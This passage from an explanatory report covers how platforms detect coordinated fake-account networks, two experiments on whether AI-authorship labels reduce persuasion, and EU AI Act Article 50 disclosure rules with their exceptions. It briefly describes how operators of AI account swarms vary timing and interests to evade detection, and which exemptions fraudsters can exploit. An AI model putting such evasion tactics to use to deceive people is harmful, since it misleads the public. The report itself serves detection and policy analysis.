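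Their third recommendation is to use technical safeguards to limit the damage from human mistakes. Given the San Diego results, an organisation that can afford only one improvement should probably choose passkeys over more training.

### Finding fake accounts by what they do

Social media platforms can look for coordinated accounts without judging whether their posts are true or machine-written. They start with behaviour that would be rare among unconnected people, such as posting the same obscure links within seconds of each other.

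Suppose users of a platform shared 100,000 different links last month, and two accounts shared 200 each. If both had chosen their links at random, they would have an average of 0.4 links in common (200 × 200 ÷ 100,000). If they have 60 in common, the accounts are connected in some way.

That connection may be innocent, because people with the same interests read the same news. Analysts therefore give more weight to rare links than to popular ones, and check whether the accounts repeatedly post at nearly the same moment. They then join the suspicious pairs into a network and look for tight clusters. The platform can also check whether the accounts in a cluster share devices or internet addresses.

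A language model can reword every post without changing any of these signals. But a football fan club or a trade union may post together, so coordination alone doesn't prove deception. Meta's rules on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" apply only if the accounts also mislead people, for example about who runs them.

A careful operator can vary the accounts' timing and give each one its own interests, as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do. The accounts are then harder to link, but they spend less time promoting the message together. When a platform does remove a network, the operator loses the accounts, and Musser notes that maintaining accounts often costs more than the content. Nobody can count the networks that platforms miss, so their overall success is hard to judge.

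### Do labels make AI text less persuasive?

Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.

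*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered both its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline as false.

The two results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while a longer message gives them reasons. In either case, an AI label doesn't help readers separate true claims from false ones. Telling people what a text is for may help more. In the experiment that revealed a chatbot's hidden instructions to some participants, knowing the chatbot's purpose made them harder to persuade.

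### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets different disclosure duties for *providers*, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and *deployers*, which use them professionally. Three of its provisions apply to text.

| Provision | Duty | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI | When this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
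| 50(2) | Providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the user's material | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| 50(4) | Deployers must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

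All three also have exceptions for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The December date comes from the EU's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *You Talkin' to Me* that this was the amendment's only extension to Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

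The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Several of the exceptions cover text that fraudsters use:

- Private correspondence isn't "published", so a phishing email needs no visible label under Article 50(4).
- Grammar correction and translation, for which scammers often use models, count as standard editing and need no machine-readable mark.
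- Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning does need a mark.
- Social media platforms that only distribute other people's AI text are not deployers. The European Commission encourages them to preserve the marks but doesn't require it.

The exception for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer examines the substance and checks the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. The guidelines also say that the public should be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility. A propaganda site with invented journalists would fail this requirement, but a regulator would have to find the people behind the site before taking action.

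Duties to label AI text constrain honest users more than fraudsters. A newspaper has an address, a reputation and revenue that can be fined, so it will probably comply. A fraudster hides their identity and already risks prison, so a fine for a missing label adds little deterrence. A label would also ruin the deception, so they have a strong reason to leave it off. If honest publishers label their AI text consistently, readers may start to assume that unlabelled text comes from a person.

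Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the text those systems generate. This could catch some dishonest users, since a scammer who uses a commercial chatbot may send marked text without knowing it. But marks are unreliable in short or edited messages, and users of open-weight models can leave them out.

The rules are likely to matter most for businesses that deceive people openly enough for a regulator to find them. A company that passes off AI characters as real people to paying customers in Europe would break Article 50(1), and the regulator wouldn't have to show that any customer lost money.
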